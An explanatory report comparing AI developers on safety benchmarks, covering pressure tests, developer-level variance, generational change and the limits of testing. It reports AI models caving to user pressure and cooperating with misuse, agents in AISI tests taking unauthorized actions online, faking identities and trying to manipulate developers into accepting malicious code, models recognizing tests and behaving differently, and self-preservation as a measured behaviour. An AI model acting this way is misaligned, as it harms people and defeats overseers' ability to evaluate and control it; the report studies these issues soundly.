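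The best and worst models are easier to identify than those in the middle. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), models at both ends of the ranking mostly kept their places when the benchmark changed, while one in the middle moved across nine positions. The small models specialized for finance and medicine moved the most, so the rankings of flagship models may be more stable. Still, the same pattern appears in the institute's table.

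### Behavior under pressure

Many safety benchmarks use single questions, but some models give in only when a user keeps pushing. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models from nine developers in 904 scenarios, including conversations with several turns. In one, a user claims startup experience to make the model withdraw an accurate criticism of a business plan. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the responses from 1 to 5, and a model passed a scenario if it got at least 4. The pass rates were:

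| | Models | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 79.9% | 90.0% | 86.6% |
| OpenAI | 4 | 64.0% | 87.1% | 74.3% |
| xAI | 1 | – | – | 66.7% |
| Moonshot | 1 | – | – | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek | 1 | – | – | 65.9% |
| Google | 4 | 61.1% | 70.9% | 64.6% |
| Alibaba | 4 | 52.7% | 65.6% | 57.1% |
| Meta | 3 | 50.6% | 57.4% | 54.3% |
| Mistral | 3 | 42.8% | 49.1% | 45.5% |

The grader was also one of the models tested, and it ranked second. Petrova and Burden found that it showed negligible favoritism toward Claude models. On 50 scenarios, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of human raters, though it often gave different reasons for a bad score than they did.

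Models differed little on openly harmful requests, where the average score was 4.65 out of 5. They differed most on protecting people's privacy, where Mistral Large 3 scored 1.22 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 5.00. A company's approach may matter more when the harm in a request isn't obvious and the model has to weigh the user's wishes against someone else's interests.

A smaller comparison also found large differences between models from the same company. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in 2025 and published the results in August. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved most robustly, while its GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more often. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* instead groups o4-mini with the models that resisted jailbreaks.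 Both could be right, since a model might resist jailbreaks but still help with some harmful requests that don't use one. Both articles report a large difference between o3 and GPT-4.1.

The two companies' most capable models have also failed in similar ways. In AISI's July 2026 tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both took unauthorized actions on the internet. Forkast reported that these included creating fake identities and trying to manipulate real developers into accepting malicious code, though no harm resulted. AISI had turned off safeguards that the public versions have, but the incident suggests that neither company's training reliably kept its models within the limits of a task.

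### How much the developer explains

If two models from one company typically differed as much as two from rival companies, knowing who made a model would hardly help predict its behavior. To check this, we can divide the variation in a set of scores into two parts. Variation between developers is how far each developer's average is from the overall average. Variation within developers is how far each model is from its own developer's average. If B is the sum of the squared distances for the first part, counted once for each model, and W is the sum for the second, the share of the variation that goes with the developer is

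B / (B + W)

For the pass rates of the 24 models in Petrova and Burden, B is about 3,475 and W about 626, so the share is 85%. Part of this is chance, because the average for any one company's few models will be high or low by luck. Sorting the 24 models at random into groups of the same sizes would give an average share of 35%. Correcting for chance lowers the 85% to about 77%.

Pass rates differed by an average of 7.5 percentage points between two models from the same developer, compared with 16.1 points between two from different developers. The developer is therefore a useful predictor of a model's pass rate in this study, but not for every company. Two OpenAI models differed by 13.6 points on average, almost as much as two models from different developers.

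The developer explains less of the variation among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three companies most likely to build the next frontier system. For their eleven models, the share is 64%, or about 55% after the correction for chance. Much of the 85% comes from the gap between Anthropic at the top and Mistral at the bottom.

Even these shares may overstate the effect of the companies' safety practices. The test included a different mix of models from each developer, and some of Alibaba's were much smaller than its largest. Closed models scored 4.05 out of 5 on average and open ones 3.41, and most developers in the study were represented by only one kind. Scores on the general factor behind the 37 behaviors also correlated at 0.72 with a measure of general capability, which corresponds to about half of their variation. A less careful company might therefore improve its score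 by building a more capable model. AISI, by contrast, found almost no relationship between capability and resistance to attack, so more capable models don't automatically have better safeguards against misuse.

Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, found a weaker connection between a model's behavior and its developer. He gave 18 models from six developers short fill-in-the-blank passages and measured tendencies such as flattery and overconfidence. Depending on the tendency, the spread of the developers' averages was 0.84 to 2.09 times the typical spread among one developer's models. In the terms used above, the developer would account for roughly 40% to 80% of the variation.

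The ranking of developers was fairly consistent. Among the five developers included in every test, Anthropic came first or second on 13 of the 14 scales that measured a fault, and Meta came last on 10. But two of the scales measured the same fault in opposite directions, and several others measured kinds of flattery, so the 14 results are not independent. Meta's position also depended heavily on one small model. Meta had the worst average on false balance (treating a weak case as equal to a strong one), but its larger Llama 3.3 did better on that scale than every Anthropic model.

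A developer's models can differ even more in how they choose between conflicting principles. Researchers working with Anthropic generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force such a choice and found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often responded very differently, "even ones from the same company". Not all of these differences concern safety, since reasonable people could also disagree about which principle should come first.

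### From one generation to the next

A current ranking would be of little use for predicting who will build the next system safely if it changed with every new model. Petrova and Burden tested an older and a newer large model from each of four developers:

| | Older model | Pass rate | Newer model | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.9% | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.0% |
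| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 64.0% | GPT-5.2 | 87.1% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.4% | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 70.9% |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | 54.9% | Llama 4 Maverick | 57.4% |

The order stayed the same, which would happen by chance one time in 24, but the gaps changed a lot. OpenAI went from 16 points behind Anthropic to 3 points behind, and its lead over Google grew from less than 2 points to 16. Part of OpenAI's gain is due to the age of its earlier model, GPT-4o, which came out about a year before Claude 4 Sonnet.

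OpenAI improved by 23 points from its older model to its newer one, which is more than the newer model's lead over Google's. In this case, a model's generation mattered at least as much as its developer. But Anthropic's older model did better than Google's newer one, so a newer generation doesn't always make up for a difference between companies.

Bosnjakovic also found that models improved between major versions. Across four such upgrades, at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, the newer model showed less of a fault in 26 of 30 comparisons. There was no such pattern for minor updates, or between a company's larger and smaller models. Companies usually retrain much more of a model for a major version, so a score from the previous version may be out of date just when a company is about to release something much more powerful.

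Concordia AI's results were less stable for companies outside the top two, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the year to the third quarter of 2025, GPT and Claude models kept low scores on its risk index in all four areas it covers: hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models became riskier and then less risky in the first three areas, while loss-of-control risk rose sharply for xAI's Grok. OpenAI's and Anthropic's good results therefore seem more consistent than the other companies' poor ones, which gives the others some room to catch up.

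### Recognized tests and future models

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts from its own tests for signs that models were deliberately doing badly. It found none, but in a few cases a model noticed the test and acted differently.

A model's ability to recognize tests could change the ranking of two developers. Suppose one company's model recognizes 40% of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves in 20% of the rest. Its measured failure rate is 12%. A rival's model that never recognizes a test and misbehaves in 15% of cases would look worse, although it would behave better in ordinary use. If the most capable models are the best at recognizing tests, the comparison will tend to favor the leading companies.

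Another weakness of public benchmarks is that developers can train their models to do well on them. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but in CAISI's assessment, the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private coding test that CAISI had written. The same could happen with safety benchmarks, so private tests such as CAISI's are better evidence of a difference between developers, even though outsiders can't check the questions.

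Good results may also fail to carry over to a more capable system with more freedom to act. A model that refuses a request for malware will not necessarily accept being shut down in the middle of a long project. Petrova and Burden tested models on 37 behaviors, and for 36 of them, models that scored well on the behavior tended to score well overall. The exception was self-preservation, which had almost no relationship to a model's general score. Self-preservation could matter a great deal if developers ever need to switch off a system more capable than they are, and a company's good record on the other 36 behaviors would do little to predict it.
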